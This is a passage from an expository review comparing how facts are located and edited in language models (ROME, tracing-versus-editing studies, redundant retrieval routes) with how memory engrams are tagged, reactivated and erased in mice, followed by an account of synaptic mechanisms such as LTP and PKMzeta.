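Meng and colleagues tested their account by changing the weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second matrix $W$ of an MLP layer as an associative memory of the kind Kohonen described. The key $k$ is the pattern of activity across the layer's hidden neurons, and the value is the layer's output, $Wk$. A fact's key can therefore involve every hidden neuron, unlike in the picture where each neuron holds its own key and value.

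To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, the editor needs a key $k_*$ that stands for the Space Needle and a value $v_*$ that leads to "Paris". The new matrix $\hat{W}$ must satisfy $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ while changing the outputs for all other keys as little as possible. With the other keys as the columns of a matrix $K$ and their values as the columns of $V$, the task is to minimise $\lVert \hat{W}K - V \rVert$ under that condition. If $W$ was already the best fit to the old pairs, the solution is

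$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,u^\top}{u^\top k_*}, \qquad u = C^{-1}k_*, \qquad C = KK^\top$$

The added term is a single outer product, as in the simple memory of capitals. It multiplies the error the edit must correct, $v_* - Wk_*$, by a direction $u$ that selects the subject. If the other keys were spread evenly in all directions, $u$ would point along $k_*$ and the edit would be a plain Hebbian correction. The matrix $C^{-1}$ turns $u$ away from directions where the other keys have large components.

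In the capitals example, France's key overlaps Spain's by 0.5, so an edit along France's key would shift Spain's answer by half as much as France's. The formula instead gives $u = (0.5, 0, 0.5, 1)$, which has a dot product of 1 with France's key and 0 with the other two, so only France's answer changes. ($C$ has no ordinary inverse here because there are only three keys in four dimensions, so this calculation uses its pseudo-inverse.) A real layer has far more keys than dimensions, so no direction has a dot product of 0 with all the other keys. ROME can only reduce the interference, using an estimate of $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text.

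To find the key, the researchers run the model on the subject's name preceded by each of 50 short random passages, and average the hidden activity at the name's last token. To find the value, they adjust the layer's output vector by gradient descent, without changing any weights, until the model completes the prompt with the new object. A second term in the objective keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the subject remains the same sort of thing. Finally, they add the outer product to the weights.

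For the evaluation, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements with paraphrases and with questions about neighbouring subjects. An edit to Pierre Curie's profession, for example, should survive rewording but leave another physicist's profession alone. They report these percentages for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 edits:

| Method | New answer more likely than the old | Same for paraphrases | Neighbours keep their true answer |
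|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Fine-tuning here means further gradient descent on the new statement. It altered the answers for most neighbours unless the weight changes were limited, and then it often taught the model only the exact wording. ROME largely avoided both problems. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from models edited with ROME and with limited fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times as likely to judge ROME's texts more consistent with the new fact, but found them somewhat less fluent.

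Dai and colleagues developed the knowledge-neuron method, which uses gradients to find a small set of hidden neurons associated with a fact. They reported that amplifying those neurons strengthened the model's expression of the fact and suppressing them weakened it. In Meng and colleagues' comparison, however, editing the weights of the chosen neurons worked barely better than making no edit. A neuron can evidently affect the expression of a fact without being a good place to edit that fact, as one would expect if the rest of the layer also contributes.

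The algebra behind ROME works for any linear step in a network, and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies the method to Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer. A rank-one edit has an unusually simple form, which may make it easier to detect. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses that form to identify which layer the edit changed.

### Why a successful edit doesn't locate a fact

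Meng and colleagues took their successful edits as confirmation that tracing had found where the model stores its facts. In GPT-2 XL, edits at the subject's last token worked best, and they generalised best in the middle layers, where the average tracing effect was large. But these results are averages over many facts, so they don't show that an edit to a particular fact works better in the layer where tracing locates that fact.

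Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this one fact at a time. They used 652 CounterFact statements that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completed correctly. For each fact they traced groups of five MLP layers and recorded the largest effect at any token. They also edited the fact with ROME at nine different layers, and scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the new answer:

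$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

Tracing results barely predicted where a fact could be edited successfully. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect at a layer and the success of editing it there was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's standard choice for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. It should have been positive if tracing finds the right place to edit. In a regression over all layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent. Edits also succeeded for many facts whose strongest traces were well outside the range that ROME and its successor usually edit, some in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20.

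One weakness of this test is that ROME's rewrite scores hardly differed between facts, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every tested layer but the last. Hase and colleagues' other experiments largely address this weakness. They repeated the analysis with scores for paraphrases and neighbours, another dataset, GPT-2 XL, and a method that locates facts by zeroing states. They also tried three more editing methods, two of them forms of fine-tuning.

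They also considered whether the mismatch arose because tracing restores a true answer while ROME installs a false one. So they tried erasing the true answer, strengthening it, and pushing the model back to whatever it had said under noise. In the task closest to tracing, they trained the model to give the true answer even with a corrupted subject. Across all these tasks and methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, and tracing explained at most another 3.2 percentage points. Tracing contributed most clearly in the task designed to imitate it, but even there it was best to edit an early-to-middle layer regardless of the trace.

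Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override information instead of replacing it at its source. A strong enough addition to the running vector at one layer may outweigh what five or ten other layers contribute. They sum up their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." If they are right, a successful edit at a layer shows only that the layer can supply the new answer, not where the old one came from.

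Part of this was already in the original paper, which conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. It relied on a report that transformer layers can be swapped with little effect on behaviour, but Hase and colleagues point out that arbitrary swaps do great damage. They accept that tracing usefully drew attention to the MLP layers and to the subject's last token, where ROME does work better on average than at other tokens. They object to using tracing to choose which layer to edit for a particular fact, and to treating a successful edit as proof of where that fact was stored.

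In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models*, Chung, Dong and colleagues (2026) claim that tracing does give useful guidance. They traced spoken questions through a model that combines an audio encoder with a language model, then edited the three layers with the largest effects. Among the language model's layers, edits worked better at the layers with the strongest traces for the last word of the subject than at those with the strongest traces for the first word. But within the better group, the layer with the strongest trace had the lowest editing score, 56.5, and the layer with the third strongest had the highest, 63.9. The comparison also included no layers with weak traces, so it provides little evidence against Hase and colleagues' result.

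### What else an edit changes

If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, the country it is in should change too, but its height shouldn't. Researchers call these consequences the ripple effects of an edit, and ROME has no step that works them out. Meng and colleagues note that an edit doesn't even carry over to the same fact stated in reverse. After an edit to the Space Needle's location, "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" still needs a separate edit, because the key for that sentence comes from "Seattle".

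Some edits do change what the model writes about related facts. When the researchers changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the edited GPT-2 XL wrote that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. These statements fit a career in medicine, but they don't follow from the edit and have no basis in history.

Each edit also slightly disturbs the outputs for other keys, and over repeated edits these disturbances add up, much like crosstalk. After enough edits, a model may lose unrelated facts or stop writing sensible text, a failure known in model editing as model collapse. *Memory in Large Language Models*, a survey by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), concludes that sequences and batches of edits readily cause changes beyond their target.

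Later methods try to limit the damage. MEMIT, the successor to ROME, solves for many edits together and spreads them over several layers, which lets it handle tens of thousands of facts. AlphaEdit restricts the change $\Delta$ to a layer's weights $W$ so that $(W + \Delta)K_0 = WK_0$ for a set of protected keys $K_0$. This keeps the layer's outputs for those keys the same, but its outputs for other keys may change.

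Chung and colleagues found that edits scored lower when they accumulated. They edited 500 CounterFact items with a multi-layer method that protected a sample of other keys and also tried to preserve earlier edits. When the changes accumulated in the language model's layers, the combined score for success, paraphrases and neighbours was 51.1, compared with 71.4 when the researchers restored the original weights after every edit. For edits to the audio layers, the corresponding scores were 63.5 and 78.8. Protecting old keys evidently didn't prevent the edits from interfering with one another.

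### Beyond the GPT family

The early evidence came almost entirely from GPT-style models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) traced facts in 17 models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. For most GPT and Llama models, restoring the early MLP layers at the subject's last token had the largest effect. Early attention layers had a larger effect in the smaller Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on one of them.

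Their follow-up tests gave conflicting evidence about what this meant. When they froze the attention layer with the most concentrated effect in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the tracing effect fell by only 8 per cent. Freezing an MLP layer reduced it by 84 per cent, which suggests that Qwen is like the other models. They then set the outputs of five neighbouring layers to zero and counted how many of the model's 50 most likely words were related to the subject. In this test, removing early attention substantially harmed the Qwen model.

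Choe and colleagues trust the zeroing test more because information can bypass a single frozen attention layer. They conclude that Qwen models store many of their facts in early attention. A simpler explanation is that early attention may assemble the subject's name. Zeroing it could then leave the MLP layers with a key for "Needle" instead of "Space Needle", and recall would fail even if attention stored no facts. There were also exceptions in other model families. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model depended on early attention in the zeroing test, and a larger Qwen-based DeepSeek model gave inconsistent results.

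Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, extended the comparison to masked diffusion models. These models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, using the text on both sides of each blank, instead of writing from left to right. They compared two such models, LLaDA and Dream, with conventional models of matching size, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Using tracing, they found the same early-to-middle MLP site at the last token of the subject in all four models. Early attention also contributed in the Qwen model, but its role was secondary.

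The site persists despite this change in training, which is surprising because a diffusion model can draw on the whole sentence at every position. Dream is weaker evidence than LLaDA because its developers started from Qwen2.5's weights, while LLaDA was trained from scratch. The effect was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models, even for facts on which both kinds of model were equally confident. Edits worked best at the subject's last token, in layers that partly overlapped with the traced site. Park and Jo therefore chose the layers by testing edits directly, as Hase and colleagues had advised.

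Even edits made in the right place often failed on LLaDA when the new answer was several tokens long. With one-token answers, 92 per cent of edits succeeded, but with four-token answers only 27 per cent did. Llama fell only from 98 to 89 per cent on the same facts. The editing method had found a value vector that worked when the whole answer was blank, but LLaDA fills in an answer piece by piece. In over half of the four-token cases where the edited model predicted every token correctly from blanks, revealing one correct token made it get at least one of the others wrong. When Park and Jo included partly filled answers in the search for the value vector, success on four-token answers rose to 73 per cent. They edited the same layers, so the failures had come mostly from how the model generates its answer and not from where they had edited the model.

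### Several routes to one fact

Tracing can show that a layer helps a model recall a fact, but not which set of layers the model needs to recall it. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for such sets in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 facts for each model. In one example, the model has to complete "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German".

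They first measured how early the model could stop processing the name. They copied the vectors at "Angela Merkel" from one layer into every later layer, which blocks further changes to them. The earliest layer at which they could do this and still get a correct answer averaged about 5 in Llama and 8 in Qwen. This agrees with earlier work that placed the retrieval of a subject's attributes in the early-to-middle layers.

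Next they removed layers within that range. They passed the vectors for "Angela Merkel" directly from one chosen layer to the next, and filled the skipped layers with activations from the same sentence about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German" and not "English", the skipped layers were unnecessary for the answer. They searched by making the longest possible jump at each step until they reached a state from which the model could answer.

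These routes averaged about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the starting vectors, so a single layer was rarely enough. At least one layer was skipped in 33 per cent of Llama's routes and 79 per cent of Qwen's. When the researchers extended the search into deeper layers, they found a different working route for 80 per cent of facts in Llama and 83 per cent in Qwen. These alternatives were longer, and the name reached a usable state much later, around layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. For about a third of facts, the start of one route worked with the end of the other.

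This gives a more detailed explanation of why tracing and editing give different results. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit succeeds when it changes a necessary step in processing the name, wherever the model stores the information that step uses. This explanation also fits what McGrath and colleagues called the hydra effect in 2023, in which other components take over when experimenters disable the usual ones.

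There is good evidence from models with quite different designs that the early-to-middle layers at the subject's last token influence recall. Restoring states there brings answers back, blocking the layers removes them, and changing the weights replaces them. The evidence doesn't show that a fact is stored only in those layers. If it were, the place where an edit works would have to depend on the individual fact, and it would be hard to explain why routes through other layers also work. There is also no good evidence yet that facts are stored only in MLP layers, since the role of early attention varies between models and tests.

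Hochman and colleagues go further and conclude that the parameters of several layers share in storing each fact. Their experiments don't quite establish this. A necessary step may store part of the fact, or it may only combine the parts of a name or convert a vector into a form that the next layer can use. Two routes to "German" can share layers, so they don't necessarily mean that the model holds two copies of the fact. They tested only some combinations of layers, so there may be many more routes than they found. It is unclear whether a model uses the deeper routes when nobody interferes with it, or whether they are leftovers from training.

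## Tagging and reactivating memories in animals

For a long time, neuroscientists could look for a memory only by removing brain tissue and seeing what the animal forgot. They cannot search a brain layer by layer, as causal tracing does in a language model. From the 1920s, the psychologist Karl Lashley trained rats in mazes, cut out parts of the cortex, and found that their performance depended on how much he removed, not where. He concluded that memories are spread throughout the cortex. *Continuing the search for the engram* (Josselyn, 2010) suggests that his choice of task and region may explain why he failed to locate a memory, because a maze probably draws on many parts of the brain, including some outside the cortex. Cutting out tissue also removes every cell in it, while the cells that carry one memory are thought to be scattered among others that don't. Newer methods select individual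 cells by whether they were active during learning.

### Marking the cells

The most common method uses *c-fos*, a gene that nerve cells switch on within minutes of being strongly active. Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012), in *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, used mice in which the on-switch of *c-fos* also controls an added gene for a protein called tTA. They injected a virus into the dentate gyrus, the stage of the hippocampus before CA3. The virus carried the gene for channelrhodopsin, a light-sensitive channel, joined to a fluorescent marker. Cells can read this gene only when tTA binds to its switch, so recently active cells glow under a microscope and respond to light. When blue light reaches them through an implanted optical fibre, the channels let in positive ions and the cells fire.

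The experimenters controlled when cells could be tagged by putting doxycycline, an antibiotic, in the mice's food. The drug prevents tTA from binding, so no cells acquire the tag while the mice are eating it. Liu and colleagues removed the drug one or two days before training and restored it immediately afterwards. The tags were still present five days later but were gone by day 30.

The tagging window was much longer than the 25 minutes of training, so the method also tagged cells that were active while the mice sat in their home cages. *Deconstruction of a Memory Engram Reveals Distinct Ensembles Recruited at Learning* describes a newer tool that tags active cells only when experimenters shine blue light on them, which gives much closer control over timing.

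*Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* (Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu, 2014) reports that about 6 per cent of cells in the dentate gyrus switch on *c-fos* when a mouse explores a new box, whether or not it receives a shock there. The share is 20 to 40 per cent in CA3 and 40 to 70 per cent in CA1, the next stage of the hippocampal circuit. The dentate gyrus is a convenient place to tag memories because few of its cells are active in any one box, and the groups active in two different boxes overlap only as much as chance would predict.

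Researchers have tested in rats how well a tag of this kind matches a cell's responses. *Fear learning induces synaptic potentiation between engram neurons in the rat lateral amygdala* reports recordings from 82 neurons that responded to a sound the animals had learned to fear. Of these, 65 also responded to blue light, which means they carried the tag. The tag therefore marked most of the cells that responded to the sound, though this figure doesn't show how many other cells it also marked.

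### Triggering a fear memory with light

Liu and colleagues first put their mice in box A for five days with the light switching on and off, and the mice hardly ever froze. (Freezing, in which a mouse stops moving, is the standard sign of fear.) They then took the mice off doxycycline and gave them foot shocks, each paired with a tone, in box B, which looked and smelled different. Back in box A, where they had never been shocked, the 12 mice froze about 15 per cent of the time when the light was on, and significantly less when it was off.

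The controls rule out several simpler explanations. Twelve mice went through the same procedure with only the fluorescent marker in their cells, not the channel. Light had no effect on them, so neither the light nor the shocks alone explain the freezing. Another 12 had the channel but received no shocks in box B. They had about as many tagged cells as the first group and did not freeze either, so firing this many dentate cells isn't frightening in itself. In five more mice, the researchers tagged the cells active in a third, harmless place and then gave shocks in box B. These mice had a fear memory, but light on the tagged cells didn't trigger it.

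Freezing 15 per cent of the time is a weak response, since mice returned to the place where they were shocked typically freeze about 60 per cent of the time. When the researchers shortened the drug-free period from two days to one, which at least halved the number of cells tagged in the home cage, light-induced freezing rose to about 25 per cent. In a separate group with the two-day period, tagging and lighting both sides of the brain instead of one raised freezing to about 35 per cent. Both results suggest that the effect depends on how selectively the light activates the right cells and how many of them it reaches. *Dietary polyphenols enhance optogenetic recall of fear memory in hippocampal dentate gyrus granule neuron subpopulations* (2018) also reports light-induced recall from the dentate gyrus, with a marker-only control.

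### Making mice fear a harmless place

Ramirez's *Implanting false memories* describes a 2013 experiment that used the same technique to create a false memory. Mice explored box A, where nothing unpleasant happened, and the experimenters tagged the active cells in the dentate gyrus. The next day the mice received shocks in box B while light reactivated the cells tagged in box A. Afterwards the eight mice froze more in box A than six marker-only controls did, but no more than usual in a third box, C.

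To test whether the mice feared any box they already knew, the team repeated the experiment with mice that had explored both A and C before the shocks. Eleven mice with reactivated A cells became afraid of A but not C. Twelve marker-only mice and nine that had the channel but received no light during the shocks feared neither box. When the team tagged the cells for C instead, the mice feared C but not A.

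This is better evidence about what the cells represent than forced recall alone. The light was off when the mice returned to box A, so they were responding to the box itself. Its sights and smells must have activated many of the cells that the light had activated during the shocks, or something closely connected to them. The term "false memory" can mislead, because the mice really had been in box A and really had been shocked. The experimenters created the link between the two.

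The false link also affected the true one. The mice froze less in box B, where they had received the shocks, than mice that had been shocked there without the light. Ramirez compares this to how an animal that learns about two signals at once associates each less strongly with the outcome.

The experiment failed in CA1 with the same settings. The cells active in boxes A and C overlapped by about 30 per cent there, compared with about 1 per cent in the dentate gyrus, and Ramirez suggests that CA1 may rely more on the timing of activity than on which cells are active. The rate of the light pulses may also have been wrong, since later studies found that CA1 works better with 4 pulses a second than with the 20 that suit the dentate gyrus. In an earlier study by Garner and colleagues, which reactivated tagged cells throughout the forebrain for much longer, mice froze only when the two contexts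 were combined.

### Removing a memory by killing cells

In the best-known erasure experiment, *Selective erasure of a fear memory* (2009), Han, Kushner and colleagues in Josselyn's laboratory influenced in advance which cells would store a memory, rather than looking for those cells afterwards. They used a virus to raise the level of CREB, a protein that controls other genes, in roughly 15 per cent of the neurons of the lateral amygdala, a region needed for learning to fear a sound. After fear training or testing, these neurons were three times as likely as their neighbours to show signs of recent activity. Josselyn thinks that extra CREB makes a neuron easier to excite, and so more likely to become part of the memory.

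The virus also made the same neurons vulnerable to diphtheria toxin, which normally leaves mouse cells unharmed. Once the mice had learned to fear a tone, the team injected the toxin and killed only those neurons. The mice then froze much less when they heard the tone, and their memory hadn't returned when the team tested them 2, 5 and 12 days later. In other mice, a virus without CREB let the toxin kill a similar number of randomly chosen amygdala neurons, and these mice remembered the tone normally.

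Two further controls make general damage to the amygdala an unlikely explanation. The mice that had lost the memory could learn to fear the tone again. When the researchers added the CREB virus only after training, killing the infected cells did not impair the memory, because those cells had no advantage while it was forming.

Han and colleagues suggest that the memory was permanently erased. That is plausible for whatever the dead cells stored, but a failure to freeze doesn't rule out traces elsewhere in the brain. Poo and colleagues describe mice that, after drug treatment, could no longer recall a fear naturally but did recall it when light activated the tagged cells. Josselyn herself says that the killed cells were probably part of a wider network. Because Han's team had steered the memory into a chosen set of cells, the result also doesn't show how concentrated the memory would have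 been in an untreated amygdala.

### Mapping one memory across the brain

In *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed...*, Roy, Park and colleagues (2022) looked for this wider network. They used mice in which a drug injection opens a window of several hours for tagging active cells. They then made the brains transparent and used software to count the tagged cells in 247 regions. Ten mice had just learned to fear a box, nine had recalled that fear a day later, and seven had stayed in their home cages.

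The team ranked regions by an "engram index", which divides the increase in active cells during learning, relative to the home cage, by the difference in active cells between learning and recall. A region scores highly if learning activates many extra cells and recall activates a similar number. After statistical checks, 117 regions remained. The index only compares numbers of cells, and learning and recall could activate equal numbers of different cells, so these regions do not necessarily all store the memory.

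To find out whether the same cells were active during learning and recall, the researchers tagged cells during learning in nine more mice and stained the cells that were active during recall three days later. In 88 regions the two groups of cells overlapped more than chance would predict, and the two methods gave the same result for about 60 per cent of the regions. The team then tagged cells in 12 regions and stimulated each region separately with light, in groups of 11 mice. Stimulating nine of the regions made the mice freeze. These were CA1 and the basolateral amygdala, which earlier work had already linked to fear memories, and seven newly identified regions in the thalamus, hypothalamus, cortex, midbrain and brainstem. Stimulation had no effect in the primary visual cortex or a touch area of the cortex, which had both failed the earlier tests, or in the mediodorsal thalamus, which had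 passed the index but not the overlap test.

The evidence for the nine regions is uneven. The researchers tried several pulse rates in each region, and in the laterodorsal tegmental nucleus of the brainstem only one worked, with a p-value of 0.01. Results from the periaqueductal gray in the midbrain are harder to interpret because this area controls freezing. Mice freeze during fear training, so some of the cells tagged there may just produce freezing, and activating them would make a mouse freeze whether or not it remembered anything. Roy and colleagues point out that activating a random set of about 20 per cent of the area's cells didn't cause freezing. This shows that the choice of cells matters, but a random set would also include fewer of the cells that produce freezing than the tagged set.

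In a separate experiment, the team used a drug to activate tagged cells in several regions at once. Adding the amygdala to CA1 increased freezing, and adding part of the thalamus increased it again, to about the level of natural recall. Adding a fourth region made no further difference. These results are consistent with the memory depending on several regions together, but activating more cells that lead to freezing could also strengthen the response.

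### Necessary, sufficient, or neither

According to Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, erasure experiments have arguably shown that groups of tagged neurons are necessary for memory-related behaviour, and forced-recall experiments have arguably shown that they are sufficient. But in the classic experiments, Han and colleagues showed necessity by killing cells in the amygdala, while Liu and colleagues showed sufficiency by activating cells in the dentate gyrus. Liu and colleagues say that the dentate cells may not be necessary, because CA1 also receives information directly from the cortex. In earlier work by the same laboratory, mice could form and recall this kind of memory without input from the dentate gyrus to CA3.

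Roy and colleagues came closer to meeting both tests in the same brain regions. In CA1 and in the basolateral amygdala, activating tagged cells with light made mice freeze in a neutral box, and silencing them with light reduced freezing in the box where the mice had been shocked. Silencing did not abolish recall, as expected if other regions also contribute.

"Sufficient" here means sufficient in an otherwise intact brain. Liu and colleagues think that the dentate cells represent the place and that the amygdala links the place to the shock. Light on the dentate gyrus therefore probably works much as the sight of box B would, by setting off activity elsewhere in the brain. Josselyn and Tonegawa (2020), in *Memory engrams*, say that such research is beginning to define the engram as "the basic unit of memory". Forced recall can't support a claim that strong, because light acts on whole cells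 and doesn't reveal which lasting change inside or between them stores the memory.

Critics also have good reason to question how these studies measure memory. Almost all the main findings about engrams in the dentate gyrus come from unpleasant experiences, as *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* points out, and researchers usually measured memory by whether the mice froze. Freezing shows that a mouse is afraid, but not what it fears or whether it remembers a particular event. Ramirez's team therefore added a test in which mice had to move. The researchers tagged the cells that were active while a mouse was in one of two connected chambers, then reactivated those cells while shocking the mouse somewhere else. The mice then avoided the chamber where the cells had been tagged, while controls spent equal time in both. This test still relied on fear, but it measured the mice's choice between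 two places.

Experimenters also infer the content of the memory from the training. Cells tagged during fear conditioning might partly represent pain or alarm, though experimenters assume they represent the box. *Orchestrated ensemble activities constitute a hippocampal memory engram* (2019) describes a way to separate these possibilities. The researchers tagged CA1 cells while mice explored a box and gave the shock a day later, when no new cells could be tagged. Activating the tagged cells still triggered recall, which supports the idea that they represented the place. This result doesn't show what the mouse remembers about the place, such as its smell, its shape or the route around it.

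The stimulation is crude. Liu and colleagues lit the tagged cells 20 times a second for three minutes at a time, so every cell the light reached received the same pulses, whereas cells normally fire at different moments. Defenders of the method reply that its effects elsewhere in the brain look at least partly natural. When Roy and colleagues activated tagged CA1 cells, the pattern of activity across 15 other regions correlated with the pattern during ordinary recall, although fewer regions were involved. In Ramirez's experiment, recalling the false fear activated the amygdala, as recalling the real one did. The light may therefore be a rough cue that the rest of the brain completes, as a Hopfield network completes a partial pattern.

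### Evidence from people

Tagging requires genetic modification and an implanted fibre, so the human evidence comes from brain damage and surgery. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed large parts of the hippocampus and neighbouring tissue from Henry Molaison, long known only as H.M., to treat his epilepsy. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new events and lost memories from the years before the operation. But he kept many older ones and could still learn some skills, such as tracing a shape while watching his hand in a mirror, without remembering that he had practised. His case is strong evidence that people need this part of the brain to form new memories of events. It also suggests that at least some older memories don't depend on it, but the damage was too large to show where any single memory was stored.

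The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated the brains of epilepsy patients with small electric currents to find the source of their seizures. Ramirez and colleagues write that 8 per cent of his patients reported vividly recalling apparently random episodes when he stimulated parts of the temporal lobe, and they take this as an early hint that certain memories have a location. This is quite weak evidence, because most patients reported no such memories and a surgeon can rarely check whether a scene that a patient describes took place. An electrode also excites whatever cells and fibres are near its tip, so even a genuine memory might be stored somewhere else.

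### Compared with editing a weight matrix

Tagging is much more selective than an electrode but much less precise than a ROME edit, which specifies the change to every weight in a matrix. After the edit, researchers can test thousands of other facts and restore the old weights. An experimenter with a light fibre can switch a set of cells on or off but can't set their individual synapses, and each cell may also take part in memories that nobody tests. ROME can write "Paris" where the model had "Seattle", while Ramirez's team could only link a place the mice already knew to a shock they actually received. In both cases, a successful result doesn't prove that the memory was stored where the researchers intervened. A language model can give a new answer after an edit to a layer that didn't store the old one, and a mouse can freeze when light activates cells that lead to the memory but don't store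 it.

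## What physically holds a memory in the brain

Everything a language model has learned is in its parameters, because training changes nothing else. Experience could change many features of a nerve cell, including the number and strength of its synapses, the channels in its membrane, the insulation around its output fibre and the chemical marks on its DNA. Experiments that tag cells and reactivate them with light can't show which of these changes holds a memory, because the light makes the whole cell fire.

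Old memories, at least, do not depend on continuous brain activity. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues note that surgeons sometimes cool a patient deeply and stop the circulation, which can silence the brain's electrical activity, yet long-term memories survive. These memories must therefore be held in something physical that persists without electrical activity. Most neuroscientists expect to find it at synapses, though the evidence is less clear than textbooks tend to suggest.

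### How a synapse becomes stronger

Researchers usually produce long-term potentiation, or LTP, by sending a rapid burst of electrical pulses down a bundle of nerve fibres. A single test pulse then causes a larger response in the receiving cells than it did before. The most studied form of LTP depends on two kinds of receptor for glutamate, the brain's main excitatory messenger (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019, *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*).

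When the sending cell releases glutamate, AMPA receptors open and let positive ions into the receiving cell, which raises its voltage. Glutamate also binds to NMDA receptors, but magnesium ions block these until the voltage has risen. An NMDA receptor therefore opens only when the sending cell is active and the receiving cell is excited at the same time, as Hebb's rule requires. Calcium then flows in and activates enzymes. The receiving cell adds AMPA receptors to the synapse, so the same amount of glutamate has a larger effect, and the dendritic spine grows. The sending cell may also begin to release more glutamate.

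This mechanism explains why LTP is specific. A synapse that received no glutamate doesn't change, even if its neighbours on the same cell do. A weak input can still strengthen if it arrives together with stronger ones, because the stronger inputs supply the rise in voltage. Calcium can also weaken a synapse, depending on how much enters, where and when.

The early phase of LTP uses proteins that the cell already has and lasts a few hours at most. To keep a synapse strong for days, the cell has to make new proteins, which it can do in its dendrites from existing RNA copies of genes. For weeks or longer, it also has to switch on genes in its nucleus. Experimenters have followed LTP in living animals for up to a year.

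The nucleus serves thousands of synapses, so something has to direct its products to the right ones. The leading explanation is that an active synapse sets a chemical tag that captures the new proteins as they arrive. Martin and colleagues tested this in neurons from *Aplysia*, a large sea snail, by growing one sensory neuron in contact with two motor neurons. Five pulses of serotonin at one synapse strengthened it for a long time and left the other unchanged. A single pulse normally has only a brief effect, but when the other synapse received five pulses, the synapse given one pulse also strengthened for a long time, apparently because the single pulse had set a tag that captured proteins made in response to the five.

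### Does changing the synapse change the memory?

Drugs and mutations that prevent LTP usually prevent learning too, and these results make up by far the largest body of evidence for the synaptic account. They show that animals need the mechanisms of LTP to form memories, but not that the strengthened synapses hold a memory afterwards. To test whether they do, researchers have to alter the synapses after the animal has learned.

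In one experiment that Abraham and colleagues describe, animals received foot shocks while light activated the nerve fibres that carry sound information to the amygdala. They learned to fear the light stimulation as if it were a sound. A pattern of light pulses that weakens synapses then abolished the fear, and a pattern that strengthens them restored it. In later work, researchers strengthened or weakened the synapses for one of two fear memories that shared many amygdala cells, and the other memory was unaffected. This is difficult to explain if a memory is a change in the whole cell. Another team erased a learned movement by shrinking the spines that had grown during practice.

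These results leave some room for doubt. Weakening the path from the ear to the amygdala might only stop the sound from reaching a memory stored further along. And no one has created a specific memory in an untrained animal by setting its synapses to the strengths that learning would have produced. The closest experiments restored a fear that the animal had already learned.

### Outlasting the molecules

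Most synaptic proteins have half-lives of two to five days. With a half-life of four days, fewer than 1 per cent of the molecules present during learning would remain a month later. In the 1980s Francis Crick and John Lisman independently suggested that a memory could outlast these molecules if they interact as a group, with the remaining members helping to recruit replacements for those that break down.

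The best-developed version involves two proteins, PKMζ and KIBRA. PKMζ is an enzyme that remains active once the cell has made it and keeps the synapse's response to glutamate high. KIBRA anchors PKMζ at recently active synapses. *PKMζ-KIBRA interactions, molecular turnover, and memory* (Hsieh, Cano and colleagues, 2026) summarises experiments the group published in 2024 with two substances that disrupt this interaction. K-ZAP is a copy of the piece of KIBRA to which PKMζ attaches, and ζ-stat is a small molecule that binds to PKMζ. Both reversed established LTP and disrupted spatial memories that mice had already formed.

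A single pair of these proteins wouldn't last long enough, because the two eventually separate and then break down quickly. According to the group's mathematical model, a cluster of three or more pairs could survive by replacing its members one at a time. *Oligomer logic of memory molecules*, a commentary on the work, agrees that pairs alone couldn't support a memory for more than a few days. Hsieh and colleagues modeled such a cluster using AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts protein shapes. In the predicted structure, ζ-stat binds where one pair attaches to the next, so the drug should break up clusters without preventing pairs from forming.

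They then trained mice to avoid a shock zone in a slowly rotating arena. The zone stayed still relative to the room, so the mice had to locate it by landmarks on the walls. Almost four weeks later, five mice received ζ-stat in the hippocampus and five received an inactive injection. Two days after the injections, when the drug was gone, the treated mice no longer avoided the zone. The delay suggests that the drug disrupted the memory itself rather than just interfering with recall. But the groups were small, and nobody has yet observed the predicted clusters at a synapse.

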